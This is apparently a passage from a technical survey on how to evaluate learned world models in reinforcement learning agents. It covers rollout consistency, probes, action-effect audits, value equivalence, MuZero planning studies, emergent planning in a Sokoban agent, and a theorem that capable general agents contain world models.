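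Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built faulty pole-balancing models that show which errors each measure misses. The task was to swing a hanging pole upright by moving a cart. At each decision, a planner tried 50 random action sequences in a copy of the true simulator and carried out the first action of the best sequence. The researchers added increasing noise to either the copy's transitions or the encoder. In two of the three cases, they also scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function.

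| Fault | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy transitions, true state as latent | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy transitions, scrambled state as latent | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Exact transitions, noisy encoder | High | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

Probes on encoded states can't detect a bad transition because probing doesn't run it. In the second case, the linear probe's low score is also a false alarm, since it comes from the scrambling and would be just as low with perfect transitions.

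Reward doesn't reveal the third fault, because the planner gets a new encoding at every decision and a small error in it often doesn't change the chosen action. LRC detects all three faults but doesn't show which part of the model causes them. Replacing the encoder or the transition with an exact version would show this, but it requires a simulator.

### High reward, poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel agents on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, controlling a pole on a moving cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained each model separately on images and on the true physical state, using four random seeds. Most of the DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agents that earned high reward despite poor rollouts were trained on images. On the cart-and-pole task, the imagined pole angle diverged from the real angle within 30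 control steps for all three image-based models. The paper gives this interval as 0.6 seconds of simulated time in one place and 0.3 in another.

Errors in velocity account for part of the problem. Probes read velocity from these models less accurately than position, and a velocity error causes a growing position error. If a model's estimate of the pole's speed is 20 degrees per second too low, that error alone puts the predicted angle about 12 degrees off after 0.6 seconds. To test this explanation, the researchers trained versions that also received the true velocities while encoding the starting state, but not during the rollout. The table again gives velocity errors relative to the error with shuffled labels.

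| Model | Input | LRC at 10 steps (%) | Velocity error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Physical state | 95.2 | 2.3 |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8 | 9.5 |
| DreamerV3 | Images and velocity | 37.9 | 8.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | Physical state | 97.4 | 1.2 |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images and velocity | 80.8 | 1.9 |
| LeWorldModel | Physical state | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| LeWorldModel | Three images | 96.7 | 10.2 |
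| LeWorldModel | Three images and velocity | 99.6 | 1.3 |

Velocity helped TD-MPC2 a great deal. DreamerV3's rollouts got worse, perhaps because only its posterior received the velocity, while the prior generates the rollout.

More accurate rollouts did not reliably lead to higher reward. A TD-MPC2 version given one image and the velocity had an LRC of 5% after 30 steps but earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 earned by the version trained on the physical state. The corresponding LeWorldModel version had an LRC of 94.4% after 30 steps but earned 195, compared with 757 for the version trained on the physical state. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accurate short rollouts are not enough for a planner that relies entirely on them.

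The paper overstates its result when it concludes that none of the models it studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. LeWorldModel trained on the physical state had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and solved the cart-and-pole task. The conclusion fits the image-based models better, but the comparison between them favours LeWorldModel. The test episodes and half of LeWorldModel's training episodes came from the same random policy, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own behaviour. Unfamiliar states may therefore explain some of DreamerV3's and TD-MPC2's low scores, though not all, because TD-MPC2 did well on random-policy episodes when it received the physical state.

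Images are also a complicated function of the physical state, which makes learning harder even when no information is missing. The researchers passed the true state through up to three invertible scrambling layers before giving it to LeWorldModel. The agent solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three. The probe's position error was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, and most people would call both results excellent.

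New observations are one reason an agent can succeed with a poor model, but how much they help varies. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared planning entirely in imagination with replanning from a real observation after every step. Replanning raised the success rate from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts, and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts, which were long enough to reach the goal.

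### Testing the effect of an action

Much of what happens in a rollout would happen whatever the agent did. A running robot keeps moving forward for a moment regardless of its next motor command, so a model can predict its position well and still get the effect of the command wrong. A planner needs that effect because its job is to choose between commands. Vakalis designed an audit that isolates it, with three checks in a fixed order:

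1. **Is the quantity readable now?** Train a probe on latents encoded from real observations and test it on new ones.
2. **Can the probe detect a real effect?** Carry out different actions from the same starting state, encode the real outcomes, and test whether the probe recovers the difference the actions made.
3. **Is the imagined effect right?** Run the same actions through the model and apply the same probe to the predicted outcomes. Compare the result with the real effect, with a prediction of no effect, and with the probe's reading of the real outcomes.

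If either of the first two checks fails, the result of the third has no clear meaning. In one audit of three TD-MPC2 runs, every test stopped at the first or second check, so the audit supported no conclusion about the models' predictions.

The main experiment used Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and measured the speed of its torso after five steps. Vakalis fixed the probe and the pass marks in advance, then scored each model on 96 groups of episodes. Each group had three starting states and six action changes. A second task, Finger Spin, used a robotic finger that spins a hinged object.

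| Model and task | Readable now (R²) | Real effect (R²) | Imagined effect (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah (3 models) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah (5 models) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin (3 models) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel passed the first two checks, but its imagined effects were far worse than a prediction of no effect. PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a frozen image encoder, did not fail as severely, but its imagined effects were too small, so its scores were near zero. On Finger Spin, only one of three LeWorldModel runs failed severely. In all eleven models, the probe did clearly worse on imagined outcomes than on real ones.

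LeWorldModel predicted changes in speed poorly on Cheetah, but this would be easy to overlook because its predicted change in the whole latent pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change (cosine 0.85–0.89). The part of the predicted change that carried speed was almost unrelated to the real change in speed and 1.7–2.6 times too large.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a latent has two coordinates, the second of which is speed. An action really changes the latent by (10, 1), and the model predicts (10, −2). The cosine is

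(10 × 10 + 1 × (−2)) / (√101 × √104) ≈ 0.96,

yet the predicted change in speed has the wrong sign and twice the size. Measured against a prediction of no change, the score for both coordinates together is 1 − 9/101 ≈ 0.91. For speed alone it is 1 − 9/1 = −8.

In Cheetah, the probe recovered only 13–20% of the variance in the real effects, which weakens the results. It was also trained on encoded latents, so it may be inaccurate on predicted latents that differ slightly from them. The results show that this probe cannot recover correct effects from LeWorldModel's predictions, but they are weaker evidence that the predictions don't contain those effects. A second probe trained on predicted latents could test this. The Finger Spin results are less dramatic but easier to trust, because the probe recovered the real effects well there.

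### TD-MPC2 models of different sizes

Vakalis also ran a simpler test, which compares several physical quantities read from a model's predictions with the real outcomes but does not isolate the effects of actions. Across five released TD-MPC2 models of different sizes, those with larger errors on this test tended to earn lower reward on Cheetah, with a rank correlation of −0.90. All five had small errors in predicting reward, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, was among the best at predicting reward and the worst at predicting the physical quantities, and it performed very badly when it planned.

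A developer who checked only the reward head would have had no warning. But the result comes from one task and five models trained with the same recipe, and two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time.

On the same test, LeWorldModel had less than half the error of a TD-MPC2 model trained on Cheetah (0.384 compared with 0.840), even though it did badly when Vakalis isolated the effects of actions. This is probably because most of the runner's motion over a few steps doesn't depend on the next commands and LeWorldModel predicts that part well.

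### Errors that actions share and errors between them

Min and colleagues separate these two kinds of error exactly. From one starting state they run K different action sequences, which gives K encoded real outcomes zⱼ and K predictions pⱼ, with averages z̄ and p̄. The mean squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖².

The first part is the error common to all the actions, and the second is the error in the differences between them. Suppose two actions really lead to positions 4 and 6, and the goal is at 20. A model that predicts 14 and 16 has a squared error of 100, all of it shared, and still picks the better action. A model that predicts 6 and 4 has a squared error of only 4, all of it in the difference, and picks the worse one. Shared error can also lead to the wrong choice. If the goal were at 10, both of the first model's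 predictions would overshoot it, and the model would pick the worse action.

Min and colleagues measured both parts for four kinds of world model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 action sequences from each. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time and checked which correction led to better choices. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. A separate study of LeWorldModel carried out the chosen actions and found that correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. Which error matters more therefore depends on the setting, and it is not always the larger one.

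They also describe the error in the differences by two numbers: g, the size of the predicted effects relative to the real ones, and c, the cosine between them. The error relative to the size of the real effects is

Q = 1 + g² − 2gc.

If the average effect is close to zero, R² is about 1 − Q, which equals −g² when c = 0. Vakalis found g values of 1.7–2.6 for LeWorldModel, which would give R² values of −2.9 to −6.8, close to the measured ones.

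The formula also suggests why PreJEPA's predicted effects were too small. For a fixed positive c, the error is lowest when g = c, so a model whose predicted effects have a cosine of 0.5 with the real ones can reduce its training loss by shrinking its predictions to half the size of the real effects.

A last experiment in the paper helps to separate prediction errors from problems with the planner's distance measure. The planner normally ranks action sequences by the distance between the predicted latent and the goal's latent. Min and colleagues replaced each predicted latent with the encoding of the real outcome and measured how well the distances ranked the sequences by physical error. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, the two-jointed arm task, the rank correlation rose from 0.464 to 0.975, so almost all of the loss came from prediction. On PushT, the block-pushing task, it rose only from 0.193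 to 0.631. Even perfect predictions would leave many PushT plans in the wrong order, because latent distance is a poor measure of progress on that task. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the distances were uninformative even with the real outcomes, so better predictions alone would not help.

Fixing the predicted effects through training has proved harder. Min and colleagues tried six training objectives in 72 runs. Several improved the predicted effects, but the researchers could not confirm that this made agents succeed more often than the same amount of ordinary training.

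### Probe scores and planning success

A good probe score is weak evidence that latent distance ranks plans correctly. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of LeWorldModel on PushT for one pass through the data. One version also learned to recover the action from two successive latents. Their own version, DA-LeWM, learned this too, and also to predict the next action from the current and goal latents. To measure how well latent distance ranked plans, they ran 64 random action sequences for each pair of start and goal, and correlated the latent distances with the real ones.

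| Version | State probe (R²) | Ranking of plans | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3 |
| With action recovery | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0 |
| With four extra training tasks | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7 |
| Without protection against collapse | −6.14 | 0.031 | 2.0 |

The probe detects the collapsed model but doesn't distinguish the other four, although their success rates range from 49.3% to 92.7%. The ranking score does better, separating the original model from its three improved versions, but it doesn't explain the largest difference. DA-LeWM succeeds far more often than the version with action recovery, yet it ranks random plans no better.

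Each row comes from a single training run, so part of the variation may be luck. The gap also shrinks with more training. After ten passes DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for the original, so most of its advantage on PushT comes from learning faster.

Wang and colleagues also derive a condition under which the ranking is certain to be right. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between μ and L, and the final latent of a rollout is off by at most ε. A plan that really ends at distance cᵢ from the goal then gets a lower latent cost than one that ends at distance cⱼ whenever

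μcⱼ > Lcᵢ + 2ε.

With μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 1, a plan that ends 3 units from the goal is certain to beat any plan that ends more than 8 units away. The condition guarantees nothing about plans that are closer together. This is a problem for a planner that searches in rounds and keeps the best candidates, because the candidates become more alike with each round. In the last round, the correlation between latent and real distance was close to zero for every version.

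### VIScore

*VIScore* combines the accuracy of rollouts with two other properties that a planner needs:

VIScore = erf( d / (2√2 σ) ) × min( m/82, 1 ) × (1 − p)

The first factor, veracity, compares the typical error σ of a rollout with d, the latent distance that corresponds to the task's tolerance for success. The function erf turns their ratio into a number between 0 and 1.

The second factor is influence. Here m measures, in nats, how many futures the actions can produce that can still be told apart despite the model's errors. An m above 82 counts as enough influence.

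Sobriety, the third factor, tests whether a planner can exploit errors in the model. The goal is the exact state that an expert's recorded actions reached, so no other actions could really end closer to it. If a short search inside the model finds actions that are predicted to end closer than the expert's, the search has found an error. The share of 64 expert examples in which this happens is p.

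For example, a model with d = 2σ has a veracity of 0.68. Its influence is 0.5 if m is 41, and its sobriety is 0.75 if the search beats the expert in 16 of the 64 examples. The product of the three is about 0.26. Influence most needs improvement because it is the lowest of the three.

The VIScore paper compares the score with success rates across training runs that were not used to set the score's constants. The table gives rank correlations with success. "Unlimited influence" means m alone, without the cap at 82.

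| Models tested | VIScore | Unlimited influence | State probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs, PushT | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| New runs, Reacher | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| New runs, Two-Room | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| New runs, three tasks pooled | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Other training methods | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| A new maze task | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Probe scores do track success across these checkpoints, though less closely. The checkpoints come from many stages of training, so some are poor in every respect, whereas the four healthy PushT models that Wang and colleagues compared all encoded the state well.

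VIScore's main advantage is that its values are comparable across tasks. Within a single task, m alone does about as well. The pooled correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because a score that only separated easy tasks from hard ones would also get a high pooled correlation.

On the cube task, the correlation was −0.29. The paper attributes this to success there depending on gripping the cube, which none of the three factors measures. The success rates also differed by no more than measurement noise, so the correlation means little. The paper describes VIScore as a diagnostic and warns that a high score doesn't guarantee success. VIScore also can't assess agents such as DreamerV3, whose actor chooses actions without searching through the model.

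### Does the model have to be accurate everywhere?

Better prediction doesn't always mean better control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem, which arises because developers train a model to predict the next step but want it to help the agent earn reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many proposed remedies.

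The mismatch persists in current models. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) found no correlation between prediction error and success on two tasks. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel on Two-Room and found that the two checkpoints with the lowest one-step error did worse than random actions when the goal was far away. It compared only three checkpoints, which also differed in how many past frames they received. Errors in longer rollouts don't fully predict success either. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) compared LeWorldModel with a new model, SALT, on the cube task. Their rollout errors were similar over much of the horizon, but their success rates differed by 26.7 percentage points.

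One response is that faithfulness is the wrong standard. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model should be accurate only where it affects value, the reward still to come. Planning methods estimate value by repeating an update of the form

(T v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where v is the current estimate, s′ the next state, and γ a discount on later rewards. The average is over the actions a policy chooses and the states that follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions v, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Suppose a light in the room flashes red or green at random and has no effect on reward. A model that always predicts red is wrong half the time, yet it is value equivalent to the truth.

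By this standard, TD-MPC2's low LRC need not be a fault, because its planner by default looks only three steps ahead before relying on a value estimate. *VPFlow* (2026) provides direct evidence for this view. An agent navigating a maze reached its goal with a model trained to predict value, although that model had a larger latent error, but a lower value error, than a model trained to predict states.

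*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment. In a small grid world, an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state matter for this task, and the other six describe distractions, such as a moving object. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the one with nearly all its error in the distractions succeeded 97% of the time, while the one with errors in the relevant numbers succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers alone.

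The principle is harder to apply to a learned model than to the grid world. The grid-world planner used only the relevant numbers, so errors in the others could not affect it. A learned latent has no such separation, and an error in one part can spread to the rest during a rollout. The researchers also knew which numbers in the grid world were relevant, and they got poor results when they tried to estimate this from a learned model.

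Value equivalence also depends on the task staying the same. In a second version of the grid world, a colour that had been a distraction determined which of two goals was safe and which was a hazard, so errors in the colour that had been harmless now ruined the plan. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. A model that has to serve any task must therefore be accurate about everything, including much that a model for a single task could ignore.

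A learned model can become less accurate when the agent's behaviour changes, even if the task stays the same. MuZero, an agent that plays board games and Atari, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own policy without reconstructing images. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) states that the theory in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) links a simplified form of MuZero's training loss to value equivalence. He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three games and measured how well their models predicted the rewards of different policies. The predictions got worse as a policy moved away from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero still plans well because its learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, but this also limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does.

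The objection holds for an agent that has a fixed reward and keeps to familiar behaviour, provided someone has measured the errors in value along the plans it considers. Accurate reward predictions are not enough, as the largest TD-MPC2 model shows. Value equivalence also does not help a developer who wants to give the agent a new goal or check its imagined futures for a danger that the reward leaves out. For example, if breaking a vase does not affect the reward, a value-equivalent model may never predict that the robot will knock it over.

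## Testing whether the agent acts on its model

A world model's predictions matter to an agent only if they affect what it does. How to test this depends on how the agent uses the model. Some agents were not built with a world model but may have formed one anyway.

| Use of the model | Examples | Test | Sign of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning at each decision | TD-MPC2, MuZero | Degrade the model, or replace it with the true simulator, while the agent plays | Performance changes |
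| Training only | DreamerV3, STORM | Patch the imagined trajectories and train a copy of the actor on them | The copy behaves differently in the real environment |
| No declared model | Sokoban agent, OpenVLA | Probe for future states and plans, then edit them | The agent follows the edited plan |

### Agents that plan at every decision

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which searches a tree of possible action sequences before each move. A learned policy, called the policy prior, suggests actions. The model predicts the latent state that follows each action, and a value estimate scores that state.

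Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched the search on and off at different stages. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the full agent gets 100.

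| Where MuZero uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

MuZero relies on its model mostly while it is learning. When Hamrick and colleagues removed the search from fully trained agents, performance fell by only 7.4 percentage points, although search after training mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points. The replacement more than doubled scores in Ms. Pacman, but the simulator also has information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts stop being edible.

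Removing the search measures how much the agent depends on planning, and replacing the model measures how much the model's errors reduce its performance. Both effects were small on most tasks, probably because the policy prior already chose good actions.

A search can fail for reasons other than an inaccurate model. When the researchers switched to a search that tries every action regardless of the prior, performance collapsed even with the true simulator. The value estimates were apparently wrong for actions the agent rarely takes.

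He et al., who found that MuZero's model predicts unfamiliar policies poorly, also tested whether the model can support planning without the policy prior. They replaced the value estimates with random rollouts so that the search depended more on the model. Without the prior, the search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, the search beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. They speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better representation of values and policies.

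Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, asked how MuZero plays so well with inaccurate rollouts. They trained it on five games, along with a decoder that turns its latent states into images. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few predicted steps but were blurry after 20. The decoded Atari images were worse, and in Breakout they didn't show the ball, yet the agent averaged 358.9 points.

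They attribute this to the search averaging values over many predicted states, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors than single values. But averaging can't remove an error that always points the same way. In Pong it made no difference, though the errors there stayed bounded. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The decoder's training shaped the latent states, so the decoded pictures may not be typical of an ordinary MuZero.

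The same kind of test would suit TD-MPC2. A researcher could compare the normal agent with three altered versions:

- the learned policy acting without the planner
- the planner with increasing noise added to its predicted latents
- the planner with its predicted latents replaced by encodings of the real outcomes, taken from a simulator

If the policy alone does as well as the full agent, planning adds little. If noise makes no difference, it may have been too weak to change which plan ranked first, so its strength needs checking.

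### Agents trained in imagination

Degrading the model during play is a poor way to test whether DreamerV3 acts on it. When the agent acts, its stochastic latent comes from the posterior, so deleting the network that outputs the prior wouldn't change its actions. Damaging the network that updates its memory would hurt the agent, but that network also carries information from earlier frames, so the damage wouldn't show that the rollouts had mattered.

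Patching the imagined rollouts during training is a better test. In Pong, for example, a researcher could train two copies of the actor from the same starting states with the same random draws. In one copy's rollouts, the researcher would edit the ball's path so that it leaves the wall at the wrong angle. If that copy then moves its paddle in the real game to where the false bounce would send the ball, it has learned from that prediction. The edit has to last through the rollout, which is hard to do.

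Lu, Xia and colleagues (July 2026) tested the world models of five such agents in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained the agents, froze their world models, and then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model. Two of the agents were TWISTER, which predicts latent states, and Simulus, which predicts image tokens. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

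| Agent | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policies also did worse on most of the 26 games in the Atari 100K benchmark: 23 for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The researchers left out DIAMOND because of the compute it required. They trained each original agent only once, and their DreamerV3 agent lost at Pong on average.

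These results don't show that the original agents ignored their models. DreamerV3's actor learns only from rollouts imagined by its model, so it must have depended on that model. But in ordinary training the agent keeps playing the real game, and the model learns from the new data. If the actor exploits an error in the model, real play tends to expose it and training can correct it, whereas a frozen model keeps the error.

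Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model needs to be accurate only near the agent's current behaviour. To test this, they froze the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent trend. Continual updating is therefore only part of the explanation.

They also ran each model with an outside controller trained in the real game. In those runs, balls vanished or reversed direction, and STORM's paddle failed to respond properly to actions. Rollouts with the agents' own policies looked consistent, so an inspector who watches only those can miss serious errors.

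An extra training loss on the pixels around the ball raised the scores of policies trained inside four of the five models by 5.8 to 12.0 points, but it did not help the fifth, STORM. The gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers used the same kind of score to choose the strength of the loss. None of the policies reached a positive average score.

### Plans in a model-free Sokoban agent

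An agent with no declared world model has no rollouts to patch, so researchers have to look for predictions in its activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this for DRC, an agent that plays Sokoban. Boxes in Sokoban can be pushed but not pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. DRC has three recurrent layers, each with a grid of activations that matches the board, and it runs all three layers three times per move.

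The researchers first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read only the 32 activations at a square did far better than probes on the raw board.

The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely.

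Finally, they edited the agent's plan in levels built with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

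| Edited layer | Agent's route (%) | Random vectors (%) | Box's route (%) | Random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These results are strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes found. The random vectors' success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so five vectors are too few for a precise baseline. The third layer's result for boxes is the most convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

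Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that the agent does this is mainly a set of examples in which it drops a bad route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) by studying the weights of another DRC agent. They found that single channels of the latent state hold the plan. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares and a "right" channel at the next two.

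The weights between these channels extend a path by one square in the correct direction, so they encode how a push changes a box's position. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. Walls produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase its last steps, which lets another route form.

To test whether the agent needs the path channels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 also let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The main findings held in four more trained networks.

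Sokoban is a favourable case because its rules are local and the network's layers have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in general.

### State changes in a robot policy

OpenVLA is a robot policy with 7 billion parameters that learned by imitating recorded actions. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (September 2025) uses probes on the policy's activations to predict how its embedding of the camera image will change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps, with data from 400 episodes. Of the 128 combinations of layer, probe type, time span and task set, 123 gave a positive R² and passed a test against shuffled labels. The best probes on activations also predicted the changes better than the best probes on the raw embeddings.

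The paper concludes that OpenVLA contains an emergent world model, but there is a simpler explanation. The network uses its activations to choose the next action, and knowing that the arm is about to move left helps to predict the next image. A probe could therefore be decoding the planned action from the activations and computing its effect itself. A fairer baseline would give the probe both the embedding and the chosen action. The comparison also favoured the activations slightly, because their score was the best result from probes on activations alone and probes on activations plus embeddings.

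An edit like those in the Sokoban study could test whether OpenVLA uses the predicted change. If the edit makes the predicted movement overshoot the target, a policy that relies on the prediction should choose a smaller movement.

### Behavioural and internal evidence

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that behavioural tests can miss a world model that is present. By this argument, anyone who claims that a network lacks a robust world model needs either evidence from its internals or a reason to think the test brought out everything the network can do.

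Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give evidence for the opposite concern, that internal evidence can make a model look more coherent than it is. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and linear probes usually recovered the current intersection. They then tested whether the transformer allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination was also the same. They call this test sequence compression, and a perfect score is 1. They also forced random detours and measured the share of trips that stayed valid.

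| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Valid, no detours | Valid, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Detours ruined the first two transformers' routes even though their probe accuracy was above 0.9. The compression score can be too strict because it counts a continuation as allowed only if each turn has a probability above 1%, so small differences near that threshold can count as errors. The random-walk transformer scored only 0.50 but handled these detours perfectly.

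Legal next moves are also weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without any information about the board.

The two positions are compatible because one concerns whether a world model is present and the other concerns whether it is coherent enough to guide behaviour. The detours show that the first two transformers don't act on a reliable map, but part of a map could still exist in their activations. Behaviour under changed conditions is the better evidence of whether an agent relies on its model, and this evidence is stronger still when editing the internal state changes the behaviour as predicted.

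### A theorem about general agents

Under some conditions, behaviour alone can prove that an agent has information about how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the rules don't change
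- the agent observes the full state and doesn't choose at random
- the agent can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including either-or combinations of such sequences
- its chance of success at each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

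|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent makes a series of bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. It must push the door 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. A competent robot picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches at about k = 70, so dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate of the probability that the door opens.

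A bet on 100 pushes has 201 sub-goals, two for each push and one for the first action. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound on the error falls to about 0.003, but that is three times the probability, so the agent may know nothing about the event. This is a serious limitation if the event is an accident.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. The researchers also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

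*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or observe only part of the state. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below 1/2, because such an agent can achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing the probability. It can do this by flipping a coin to pick its side of each bet and then pursuing that side competently.

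The theorem doesn't show where in the network the model sits or whether the agent plans with it. An agent "contains" a model in the theorem's sense if someone can work out the probabilities from the agent's policy. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also qualify, although it makes no predictions. The theorem doesn't apply to a DreamerV3 agent trained only on Breakout, because that agent doesn't take goals as input, so nobody can offer it the bets. The method can also underestimate what an agent knows about its environment if the agent plans badly, and Richens and colleagues note that probes might succeed there.

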